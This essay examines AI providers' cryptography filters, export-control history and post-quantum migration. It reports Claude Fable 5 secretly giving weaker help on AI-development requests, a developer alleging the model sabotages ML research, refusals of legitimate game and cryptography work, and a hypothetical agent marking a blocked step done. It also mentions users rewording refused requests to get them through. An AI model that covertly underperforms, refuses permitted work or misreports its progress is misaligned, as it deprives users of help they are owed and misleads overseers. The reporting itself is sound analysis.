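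In June, Claude Fable 5 drew complaints for a different reason. Anthropic had built the model to detect requests about developing advanced AI models and to give less effective help with them, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this only in the system card, a long technical document. After an outcry, the company agreed to make these limits visible. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the restriction removed altogether. Anthropic apologised in a statement to Fortune (2026) but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. In October, it replaced the single access level in its programme for verified security professionals with three.

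Even after the apology, a developer in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) alleges that Claude tries to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that the company doesn't degrade such answers when the model is running, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Bad code from Fable 5.2 could therefore result from deliberate training, an ordinary mistake, or something else, and a user can't tell which from the code alone.

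### The refused board games

The game projects come closest to a reported topic ban, though such reports can be hard to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, describes a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. The developer said that around 27 October Claude Code began receiving an instruction from Anthropic's servers not to reproduce games. The developer objected that a rule about "games" can't distinguish piracy from commissioned work.

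The developer later added that Claude had kept working on the projects after the rule supposedly arrived, and began refusing only when asked to check whether the rule affected them. New sessions on the same code then refused too. Another user suggested that the first refusal had been saved in the project's notes or version history, and that each new session was reading it. If so, the developer's question helped cause the later refusals.

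Anthropic had not announced such a rule. Its support chatbot told the developer that the policy applied to everyone without exception, but a chatbot is not a reliable source on an unpublished policy. People on the thread also disagreed about whether the work was legitimate, and one argued that it was legitimate only if the rights holders had commissioned it. Separately, other game developers reported that month that Claude Code's cybersecurity filter had flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game.

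Complaints like these can prove that a certain kind of block occurs, especially when the user publishes the exact message and other people can reproduce it, but they can't show how often it occurs. Thirty complaints might come from thirty affected sessions or from ten thousand, because people who are blocked may switch to another model without reporting it. Hardly anyone posts about the sessions in which Claude edited a file without trouble.

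### Reports from cryptographers

The December reports from cryptographers contain even less evidence. Grubbs, a cryptographer, wrote on 8 December that models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic research, including some work that the same models would have helped with only weeks earlier. He is well placed to hear about such refusals, but he doesn't name the colleagues or the models, or quote any of the requests.

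He was already hearing these reports when Anthropic announced its cryptanalysis safeguards, so their launch can't easily explain the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards three days earlier, and one company may have started using them early. An existing cybersecurity filter could also have been responsible.

These reports, even if all accurate, concern research, and none of the complaints described here is about a login form, a password hash, a signed token or a TLS certificate. That is mildly reassuring, because engineers write such code constantly and complain in public when a tool stops working. But the new safeguards had been running for only about a day by 9 December, and a rare fault could easily go unreported for longer than that.

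Someone could test this directly at little cost by sending the current models several thousand ordinary requests about cookies, password storage and certificates, some as single questions and some inside real projects, and counting the filters' blocks separately from the models' refusals. If none of 3,000 independent requests was blocked or refused, the true failure rate for requests of that kind would very likely be below 0.1%.

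## What does a wrongly blocked request cost an engineer?

Most wrongly blocked requests probably take an engineer a few minutes to reword. A block is far more harmful if it stops an agent halfway through a change, or if the engineer gives up on AI help and ships worse code. But AI models make mistakes with cryptography too, so losing their help doesn't always make the software less secure.

### What engineers do next

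An engineer's easiest response to a blocked request is to reword it. Anthropic tells users of its Fable models that editing the message before retrying often helps, and Campbell and colleagues got some refused requests through by rewriting them. Rewording is harder when the text that triggered the refusal was in a file that a coding agent opened, because the engineer may never have looked at that file.

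The engineer can also use a weaker model, and sometimes Anthropic's software makes the switch automatically. When a filter stops a request to Fable in the chat app, the app moves the conversation to a less capable Opus model, where it stays until the user changes it back. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" caused this switch, although the model soon began answering the question normally. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, some flagged requests on Opus 5.5 go to a weaker model and others stop. The December announcement doesn't specify which happens to a request flagged as cryptanalysis.

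Some blocked users wait for approval. Helton applied to the programme for verified security professionals after Claude Code blocked his question about git hooks, and Anthropic approved him a few days later. Approval would not help an engineer blocked by the new cryptanalysis filter, because the filter applies to approved users too.

Blocks can also cost money. If Anthropic blocks a request partway through Claude's answer, the customer pays for the input and whatever Claude had already written. A coding agent may send a very long history with each step, so the input can be most of the bill. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks before Claude starts to answer. It does charge for such early blocks in biology and two other categories, where it reports its lowest false-positive rates, which suggests that its filter makes more mistakes in cybersecurity.

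Engineers who stop asking after a block might copy login code from an old project, including its insecure `SHA-256(key + payload)`, or write new code without help. Someone with a deadline might leave the backups unencrypted. These outcomes are plausible, but nobody appears to have tracked engineers to see how often they happen.

### When an agent is doing the work

Campbell and colleagues argue that a person can rephrase a refused request or do the job by hand, while an agent may fail silently and report that it has finished. They didn't test this, but it is easy to see how it could happen. *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's documentation, explains that a blocked request comes back with the status code 200, which on the web means success. Only the `stop_reason` field shows the refusal. Here is an invented program that runs an agent and misses it:

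```
reply = ask_model("Make verify_token() reject expired tokens")
if reply.status == 200:
    mark_step_done()
```

The program marks the step as done even if the model never wrote the check. Ordinary tests may not reveal this, because customers with valid tokens can still log in.

Developers can reduce the problem by naming a fallback model, which Anthropic's system tries after a block. But Anthropic warns in a developer guide that if the fallback is overloaded, the step still returns a refusal, along with the name of a model to try directly. An agent needs code to handle that case as well.

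Blocking a task partway through can do more harm than refusing it at the start. The unofficial page *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* includes a complaint that Claude Code blocked a request while setting eFuses, then blocked later messages too. An eFuse is a switch in a chip that a manufacturer can set only once, often to lock in security settings. If an agent stopped after setting half of them, the device could be impossible to repair. This damage is an inference, since the complaints describe only the blocks.

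### How often cryptographic code goes wrong

Programmers were misusing cryptography long before they had AI models. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) cites a study by Egele and colleagues, who found that 10,327 of the 11,748 Android apps they examined, or 88%, misused at least one cryptographic function. Lazar and colleagues traced most of the publicly reported cryptographic vulnerabilities they studied to applications that used cryptography badly, for example by putting a key in the source code.

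Recent tests also found frequent mistakes in AI-written code. Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, asked GPT-5.5 and the older open model Llama 3.3 70B to write short Java programs for 12 security tasks, such as deriving a key from a password. They worded each task three ways and collected 30 programs per wording. When the prompt didn't mention security, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs (those that compiled and used the required functions) contained at least one of 13 known mistakes, compared with 58.5% of Llama's. Results varied widely by task. Neither model made a detected mistake with digital signatures, but every valid program that Llama wrote for a message authentication code had one.

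GPT-5.5 would probably do better at work than these rates suggest. The researchers turned off its reasoning and gave it one attempt, without letting it run or revise the code. They also asked for a complete demonstration program in a single class, which encourages the model to write a key into the source, one of the 13 mistakes.

In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) report even higher rates for Python. They gave seven models 150 tasks, each in a neutral version, one that asked for secure code and one that encouraged a mistake. The share of answers with a flaw ranged from 56.0% for the small Qwen2.5 Coder to 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asking for secure code hardly helped, lowering the average from 74.2% to 71.7%.

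The small model's result as the safest is surprising, and may only reflect that it wrote less code, which left fewer places for mistakes. GPT-4o did the scoring and was about 86% accurate on a sample that people checked. The list of 58 flaws included some that wouldn't let an attacker in by themselves, such as making a signature method hard to replace later.

Elsayed and colleagues show how much severity matters. They collected 240 Rust programs for authenticated encryption from three older models, and only 56 compiled. Their checker flagged 32 of the 56 (57%), and all 32 had the same moderate fault, which was that they would crash if decryption failed. Two of the 56 (3.6%) also had a critical flaw. One contained a fixed key, and the other reused a nonce, a number that must be different for every message under the same key.

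*Many Repairs, One Direction* (October 2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes raised the share of secure answers by 5 to 15 percentage points across five models.

Better instructions can also help a great deal. A short request for secure, modern code cut GPT-5.5's rate in the Java study by 18.9 points. When Lu and colleagues instead added notes on common mistakes, explaining the security consequence of each and how to avoid it, they found none of the 13 mistakes in 1,016 valid programs. The notes covered the same mistakes they tested for, so the result is only weak evidence about other flaws. It is still a problem for broad filters, because a prompt full of warnings about attacks is more likely to trigger one than the bare prompt that produced flawed code over a third of the time.

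Testing whether a block makes software less secure would require comparing engineers doing the same tasks with and without a current model. Perry and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023 and found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code. Manolov and colleagues note that such people can also be overconfident in the result. The assistants in the 2023 study are several generations old, and a current model may well do better than the engineer alone. Until someone repeats the experiment, nobody can say that every block on writing new code is a loss for security. Blocking a review of existing code is harder to defend, since the code will go into use either way and the review might have caught a mistake.

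### Moving a login token to a post-quantum signature

Suppose a company has a login service that gives each customer a signed token, which the shop, billing and support services check. Only the login service has the private key, so a thief who breaks into the support service can't make tokens. The company signs tokens with ES256, an elliptic-curve signature, but decides to move to ML-DSA after the NSA's call to migrate. *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption* (Prorock and Steele, 2026), a standard published in May, sets out how to use ML-DSA in web tokens.

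The work has six steps. The last column of this table is a judgement about a filter that reacts to vocabulary and context, and nobody has measured it.

| Step | A typical request | Would a broad filter interrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | "Find everything that relies on elliptic curves or RSA and rank it by how exposed it is." | Probably, because the answer looks like a list of targets |
| Library choice | "Which token libraries for Node.js support ML-DSA-44?" | Probably not |
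| Larger signatures | "The browser is dropping our login cookie. What can we cut?" | Probably not |
| Running both methods | "Accept ES256 and ML-DSA tokens until June." | Possibly |
| Key rotation | "Replace the signing key without logging everyone out." | Possibly, because the agent will read files about private keys |
| Testing | "Forge a token with the wrong key and check that billing rejects it." | Very likely |

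A strict topic ban would stop nearly all of these, although none of them asks for a new attack.

*ACTS* (2026), a test of how well AI models identify ciphers, describes the migration to quantum-safe cryptography as partly an inventory problem, because organisations have to find out which algorithms they run and where. AI models can help with this. *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing* (2026) tried an AI-assisted search on open-source projects that included python-jose and node-jsonwebtoken, two libraries for login tokens. The search must also identify what doesn't need to change, such as tokens that rely on HMAC.

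An engineer choosing a library needs one that follows some easily missed rules. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* requires a program to reject any signature or public key of the wrong length. It also requires the program to erase sensitive intermediate values, and gives signatures used as login secrets as an example of where this matters. ML-DSA, the algorithm it defines, lets an application mix in a label called a context, but a draft token standard from the IETF, an internet standards body, requires the context to be empty. An engineer who copies ML-DSA code from another kind of program could easily leave a context in, and other companies' software would reject the tokens.

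**Larger signatures.** Tokens carry signatures as text, which makes them about a third longer:

| Signature | Size in bytes | Characters in a token |
|---|---|---|
| ES256 | 64 | 86 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 3,227 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 4,412 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 6,170 |
| SLH-DSA, smallest | 7,856 | 10,475 |
| SLH-DSA, fast version | 17,088 | 22,784 |

The ML-DSA sizes are from Open Quantum Safe, a project that maintains post-quantum software. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) gives those for SLH-DSA, NIST's more conservative standard, which relies only on hash functions. (The SLH-DSA rows are for its lowest security level.)

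Browsers generally limit a cookie to about 4,096 bytes. A base64-encoded ML-DSA-44 signature leaves fewer than 900 of them for everything else, and an encoded ML-DSA-65 signature doesn't fit at all. The team may have to keep the login token on the server and put only a session ID in the cookie. This is ordinary web engineering, but the engineer needs to know about the size limit before it stops customers from logging in.

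The services can't all switch signature methods at the same moment. For device updates, *The First COSE Implementation with ML-DSA* describes a method in which the publisher attaches both an old and a new signature, and each device checks the one it supports. The usual compact web token, however, has room for only one signature. *PQ/T Hybrid Composite Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (Prabel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes joining an ML-DSA signature and an elliptic-curve one into a single value, but older software can't check the combined value. So the team first updates every service to accept both kinds of token, and only then has the login service start issuing the new kind.

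**Key rotation.** If tokens last an hour, the team waits an hour after the change for the old ones to expire. It must then remove the old public key from every service and stop accepting ES256. The IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains that the danger with signatures is an attacker forging one while somebody still trusts the public key. Recorded traffic, the main worry with encryption, matters much less here.

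An agent blocked just before this point would leave a migration that looks finished. The login service issues ML-DSA tokens, customers can log in and the usual tests pass. But billing still accepts ES256, so anyone who learns to forge an elliptic-curve signature can still get into any account. The test that needs a forged token is the most likely to reveal this.

*Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (Alquwayfili, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) tested agents on moving a small file-signing program from RSA to ML-DSA-44. Alquwayfili then ran 40 checks on the result, using a separate program, OpenSSL, to make and verify signatures. Among 160 attempts by open models, twelve final programs accepted their own signatures but failed the outside checks. Some stored keys in a format that they could read but OpenSSL could not. An agent that writes both the code and the tests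 can make the same mistake in each.

The choice of model mattered a great deal. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed all 40 checks in both trials, taking about three to seven minutes. Two small open models, Qwen3-Coder and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, failed all 80 of their attempts. Anthropic's fallback models are almost certainly better than those two, but Alquwayfili didn't test them. Advice to use a weaker model may therefore be harmless for work on a cookie but bad for a migration.

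### Who has fewer alternatives

A block on this kind of work does more harm now than it would have a year ago, because many teams have to do it at once and few have done it before. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), a paper on small and medium-sized firms, notes that post-quantum signatures are well behind post-quantum encryption in practice. US federal policy also gave signatures an extra year. That made sense when forging a signature seemed to require a future quantum computer, but it makes less sense if AI models have found a weakness in elliptic curves that ordinary computers can exploit.

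Engineers also have few examples to learn from. *PQC-Corpus* (2026) gathers the development histories of post-quantum work in 179 code repositories, partly because researchers have rarely studied how teams migrate to post-quantum cryptography. The best-known migrations are at Meta, Amazon, Google and Apple, which have cryptographers on staff.

Grubbs suspects that companies such as Google and Oracle will negotiate exceptions to the new limits, while small companies, startups and independent researchers will not be able to. No such exception is public. Even if large companies get no exceptions, a small firm has more to lose from a block because it may have nobody else to ask. It is also the most likely to be harmed by bad AI help, because it may have nobody to catch the model's mistakes.

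Many small firms can wait for their token library to add ML-DSA and then change a few settings. The library's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to write the code that reads keys and rejects malformed signatures. That code is the part most likely to set off a filter, and every project that uses the library has to wait for it.

A maintainer without special access can run an open model that no company filters. In Alquwayfili's tests, Qwen3.8, an open model small enough to run on one professional graphics card, completed the migration in 36 of 40 attempts. But it needed room for a long conversation, and with a quarter of that room it succeeded only four times.

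## What did earlier legal controls on cryptography do to software?

For decades after the Second World War, US law treated encryption software as a weapon, and companies needed the government's permission to sell it abroad. The rules slowed the spread of strong encryption, even inside the United States, where anyone could legally use it. They also left weak settings in web servers that attackers could still exploit in 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules. Code that only checked logins or signatures faced looser rules from the late 1980s.

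### How encryption became a munition

The US has two systems of export control. The State Department licenses munitions, and the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" goods, such as vehicles, that have both military and civilian uses. After the war, nearly all the buyers of cryptography were governments and armies. The State Department therefore classed all of it as munitions, whatever it was for, according to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. (Whitfield Diffie is one of the inventors of public-key cryptography.)

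A munitions exporter needed a licence that named the customer, and approval could take weeks or months. Naming the customer was impractical for software sold through shops, because the publisher didn't know who would buy it. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, and a company could challenge its decision before a judge, but the State Department had no deadline and the courts could not review its licensing decisions.

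Officials first tried to separate military from civilian cryptography by strength. This didn't work, because a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

Separating it by purpose was easier. The government mainly wanted to go on reading foreign communications, and authentication tags didn't get in the way of that. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives the dates of the early changes, to which this table adds the later ones:

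| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Before 1983 | Every export of cryptography needs its own State Department licence |
| 1987 | Products that don't provide secrecy can move to the Commerce Department, case by case |
| 1990 | All such products move |
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit encryption moves |
| December 1996 | Most other non-military encryption moves |
| January 2000 | The Commerce Department exempts publicly available source code from licensing and relaxes its other rules |

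By 1996, a product automatically fell under the Commerce Department's export controls if its cryptography only authenticated users, controlled access or protected data from changes. A library that signed cookies with HMAC would have qualified, but it would have been classed as a munition if it could also encrypt them with a strong key.

### Kerberos without its encryption

MIT developed Kerberos, a login system for large networks. Version 4 proved a user's identity with small messages encrypted using DES, then the US standard cipher. Although Kerberos was built for authentication, MIT could not freely export it because the cipher it contained could encrypt any data.

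MIT's developers made an export version of Kerberos, known as Bones. *Kerberos availability* (Riley, 1995) describes it as Kerberos with the encryption routines and all calls to them removed. Five years after the exemption for authentication, someone in Mexico who needed a login service for their centre asked MIT's mailing list how to get the real Kerberos. One reply warned that Bones lets programs run but provides no security. *Exporting Kerberos* (Smxrgrav, 1995) recommended an alternative called eBones.

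Eric Young, at Bond University in Australia, made eBones by adding his own DES code to MIT's stripped version. Oxbrow (1990), in *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)*, forwarded Young's announcement to MIT's mailing list and gave the address of an Australian server that had eBones. Safari Books Online's *Kerberos 4* explains that American export rules didn't apply to the encryption because Young had written it outside the US, so people could legally use eBones anywhere.

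The exemption probably failed to help Kerberos because it covered only products limited to authentication. The National Research Council also notes that when the government removed an encryption program from the munitions list, it usually removed only the compiled version. The source code, which a buyer could easily modify, generally stayed on the list.

Removing the encryption therefore gained the government very little in this case, and it gave a programmer overseas a reason to write his own encryption code. Young's *KERBEROS* (1995), which explains how to use his DES library with Bones, survives in a copy of the OpenSSL source code. OpenSSL became one of the most widely used TLS libraries.

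### Forty-bit browsers

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, on faster approval for products with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years to try every possible 56-bit key for DES.

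A second condition limited the numbers in the public-key method, which the two sides used to agree on the 40-bit key, to at most 512 bits. The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter rather than in the official register of regulations, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

Web encryption arrived while these limits were in force. To comply, the designers of SSL, the forerunner of TLS, included deliberately weak "export" cipher suites. TLS 1.0 still had them in 1999. An exported browser might support nothing stronger, so a site that wanted foreign visitors had a reason to accept the weak suites.

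American companies could sell products with strong cryptography at home, but Diffie and Landau explain why many had little incentive to do so. A typical computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Two versions cost more to build and had to work with each other, and the stronger one showed foreign customers that they were getting a weaker product. The controls therefore limited strong cryptography inside the US as well, although no law restricted its use there.

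### FREAK and Logjam

Browsers eventually stopped offering the export suites, but many servers kept accepting them. Administrators could leave the old setting on without visibly breaking anything.

In March 2015, researchers led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at INRIA in Paris announced an attack called FREAK. Several browsers had a bug that made them accept a 512-bit RSA key even when they had asked for normal encryption. If the server still supported export suites, an attacker who controlled the network between browser and server could force the connection to use the weak key. Keys of that size were hard to break in the early 1990s, but by 2015 researchers could factor one within hours on rented computers, at a cost of around $100 according to Threatpost.

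Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports daily scans of the internet for servers that accepted export-grade RSA:

| HTTPS servers scanned | Accepting on 3 March 2015 | Accepting at the page's last update |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

LWN noted that the affected sites included the NSA's own. The percentages measure how many servers had the weak setting, not how many connections anyone attacked. An attack also required the visitor to have a vulnerable browser, and Chrome on Windows and current versions of Firefox were safe.

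Logjam, which became public that May, affected Diffie-Hellman, another common way for a browser and a server to agree on a key. This time the flaw was in TLS itself. The server signed its part of the key exchange, but the signature didn't cover which cipher suite it had chosen, so a browser could mistake a weak export key for an ordinary one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4% of HTTPS sites in the top million, about 45,000, were vulnerable.

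Diffie-Hellman servers can share a standard prime, and 82% of the vulnerable ones used the same 512-bit prime, which was supplied with the Apache web server. Most of the computation in an attack depends only on the prime, so after a week of computing for that one, the researchers could break individual connections that used it in about a minute each.

The export rules were one of several causes. Programmers introduced the FREAK bugs, the designers of TLS left in the flaw that Logjam exploits, and administrators kept obsolete settings for fifteen years. But without the rules, TLS would have had no deliberately weak mode for an attacker to force a connection into. Adrian and colleagues add that the 512-bit limit was meant to let only the NSA break the encryption. Two decades of better algorithms and faster computers made the same attack feasible for a university.

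### Attempts to control research

Until the 1970s, cryptography research in the US was almost entirely military. Then IBM's work on DES and the academic invention of public-key cryptography led to many papers and conferences. The government wanted powers over cryptography research like those it claimed over nuclear weapons research, where new information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it.

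Around 1980 the NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for its opinion before publishing. Diffie and Landau call the effort "a dramatic failure", and say the government soon realised that it could still control what companies sold.

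Export law could also reach research. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, such as those used inside HMAC. He thought this distinction was absurd because it is easy to build an encryption method around a hash function. To prove it, he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that uses a hash function to encrypt. The code he sent to the State Department did not include the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything on its own.

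*Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) recounts that the State Department told Bernstein his encryption program, Snuffle, was a munition. He needed a licence to export the code, a set of instructions in English, and his academic paper. The department withdrew its claim over the paper in 1995, after he sued. In a statement for the same case, a man named Junger said the rules had caused him to censor his own publications.

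In May 1999 two of the three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. Officials could refuse a licence on the vague ground of "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" or delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and applicants who were refused couldn't go to court. The rules required a licence for source code on a floppy disk but not for the same code on paper.

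The ruling didn't last as a precedent. That September, the Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) and withdrew the May opinion. The government announced new rules before the rehearing could take place. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the January 2000 change let the Commerce Department exempt publicly available source code from licensing. Bernstein thought the new rules were still unconstitutional and amended his complaint in 2002.

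### What the rules exempt now

The earlier reform, in December 1996, had changed less than it seemed to. President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but the staff who handled it moved too, and Bernstein added Commerce to his lawsuit. Later in the decade, the government approved exports of encryption with any key length to some buyers, including insurers and online merchants in 45 countries. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that restrictions remained on products for private email.

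The rules of 2000 went much further, and today authentication and digital signatures are outside the main encryption control, an entry called 5A002.a. *Cryptography for Data Confidentiality*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system, explains that this entry covers cryptography that keeps data secret. It excludes products whose cryptography only authenticates, signs or protects data from changes. The definition of authentication also includes encryption used directly to protect passwords.

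A program that only signs cookies, checks passwords or verifies software updates therefore falls outside the entry. It could still be controlled for another reason, such as the hardware it runs on. Encrypted backups and TLS connections keep data secret, so the exemption doesn't cover them, but under a general exception most products that use them can be exported to most countries. Publicly available software can fall outside the regulations. The munitions list still includes encryption designed for military systems.

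Tools for *breaking* cryptography have a separate entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2017) flowchart for exporters places "cryptanalytic" items under 5A004.a, which requires a formal classification before export. US export law thus already distinguishes between using cryptography and attacking it, though it took decades to replace a rule on the whole subject with one that makes this distinction.

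Some export limits also remain. MIT now offers its historic Kerberos releases for download, but warns that the US prohibits exporting encryption source code to certain countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

### Did the controls work?

Earlier legal controls on cryptography partly achieved the government's aims. The National Research Council concluded that officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to monitor commercial products. Senior intelligence officials didn't expect to stop encryption in the long run, so its widespread use today doesn't by itself show that the policy failed.

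Diffie and Landau criticized the controls but call them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography at home and abroad. Froomkin, in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, also thought the controls probably slowed its spread inside the US. The delay may have helped the NSA a lot. Even weak encryption hinders mass surveillance, because an interception system must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. The amount of intelligence gained from the delay is secret, so outsiders can't compare it with the harm the delay did.

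The controls were much worse at stopping people who went looking for strong encryption. Besides eBones, they could get Phil Zimmermann's email program PGP, whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did nothing.

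A foreign spy could use PGP, but ordinary customers used whatever encryption came with their browser. The policy's main effect was therefore to keep strong encryption out of ordinary products, which helped the NSA but left those products' users less secure.

### How similar is an AI filter?

Export law weakened the software itself. Anyone using a 40-bit browser had weak encryption, whether they knew it or not, and companies built the weak modes into a standard that outlived the law. An AI provider's filter only withholds one tool's help, so an engineer can still write strong encryption by hand or ask another model. The filter may leave existing bugs unfixed, but it doesn't require anyone to add a vulnerability. The FREAK and Logjam attacks are therefore good evidence against weakening cryptography on purpose, but we can't infer much from them about what AI filters will do.

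The aims also differ. The US government restricted strong encryption partly so that it could keep breaking the encryption other people used. Anthropic restricts research on breaking encryption and says it doesn't intend to stop anyone from adding encryption to an app. A model that refused every request about cryptography would be closer to the rule before 1983, which made no exception for login systems.

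Kerberos is the more useful precedent for that kind of ban. The US government had no need to keep a login system out of Mexico, but Kerberos contained DES, and the rule depended on what was in the code as well as what the code was for. A filter that reacts to the word "DES" in a login module would be wrong in much the same way. Users abroad could use eBones, a full implementation of Kerberos, instead. An engineer today might turn to an open model, which may be a poorer substitute.

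People whose requests a classifier has blocked may share Bernstein's complaints about vague criteria and the lack of an appeal. However, the First Amendment limits the government and doesn't oblige a private company to answer questions. Customers can also change providers, while Bernstein had no alternative to the State Department. Grubbs nevertheless thinks the new limits could lead to the control over research that the NSA has sought for half a century. If the government made such limits compulsory for every American provider, switching between them would no longer help, and the export controls would be a much closer comparison.

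## Should AI help with research on breaking cryptography?

It makes sense to stop commercial AI models from developing new attacks on RSA and elliptic curves while the world replaces both methods. The case for stopping such research everywhere, or permanently, is much weaker. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that someone should look for weaknesses, but they disagree about who should look, who should see the results first and how long any limits should last.

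### The case for a restriction

An attack on a widely used method threatens everyone who relies on it at about the same time. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gives this as his reason for wanting a law: "Without reliable encryption, every aspect of our societies would be put at risk" (CNA, *Microsoft sounds alarm on AI risks, urges self-improvement limits*, 2026). Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, had warned in September that private messaging and web browsing depend on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn.

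Replacing a broken cryptographic method takes years. *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, from Tom's Hardware, cites an older NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. Some equipment can't be updated. An attacker who can break the old method could still use that ability against the slowest organisations long after the fastest had switched.

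Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when an attack becomes available. The NSA said on 2 December that adversaries were already doing this (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). It had given a similar warning with two other US agencies in its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). At that time, spies seemed to need a quantum computer, which might be many years away. If AI finds an attack that runs on ordinary computers, they won't have to wait for a quantum computer.

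Delaying a practical attack only partly protects recorded traffic. Suppose a hospital sends patient records over connections that use elliptic curves, each record must stay secret for ten years, and somebody has recorded all of them. The hospital finishes its migration at the start of 2030. If a practical attack appears at the start of 2028, it exposes twelve years of records, those sent from 2018 through 2029. If the attack appears a year later, the 2018 records no longer need protection, so it exposes eleven years of records. Finishing the migration a year earlier would also reduce the total to eleven years.

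Delay works better for signatures, because forged login tokens are useless once a company stops accepting that type of signature. A restriction that lasted until then would prevent the harm entirely.

The best reason to treat an AI company's customers differently from its own researchers is that nobody can withdraw an attack once it is public. Anthropic can keep an attack secret if its own staff find it, but a customer who finds one with Claude might publish it or sell it to a foreign intelligence service. An honest academic would be more careful, but Anthropic usually can't tell from a conversation which kind of customer it has.

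### What the laboratories and the government want

Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep testing their own models while limiting what customers can do. In the joint statement, they say that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, and that they have pressed the government to move quickly and responsibly. They have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

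In podcast remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Sam Altman calls cryptography "a huge national security issue" and predicts that the government will set "the rules of engagement". He expects officials to have strong opinions about where the work happens, and thinks they should decide the order in which changes happen and how people verify new algorithms.

The NSA has said much less in public about what it wants from AI companies. It urges everyone to migrate, and Grubbs notes that it describes its work with the laboratories as protecting their research and staff from foreign espionage. What is known of its proposed rules comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, in the report carried by Geo News. They described three ideas:

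- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Commercial users would be less able to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant finding from AI-assisted code-breaking.

The second idea resembles the rule Anthropic has already adopted. The other two would change who can do the research and who controls the results.

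Security clearances are common for company staff who do secret government work, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The laboratories employ many foreign experts, so if clearances were required, they would have to get exemptions or reserve important research for American staff. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

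A problem with the first-look proposal is that the NSA could have a reason to keep a weakness secret and use it, because the agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 damaged trust in the agency by revealing that it had secretly influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

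The NSA's recent behaviour is more reassuring. According to the Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes, the companies told the agency privately about the new weaknesses, and it warned the public sooner than they expected. But it didn't name the affected methods, so outsiders can't judge how much useful information it held back.

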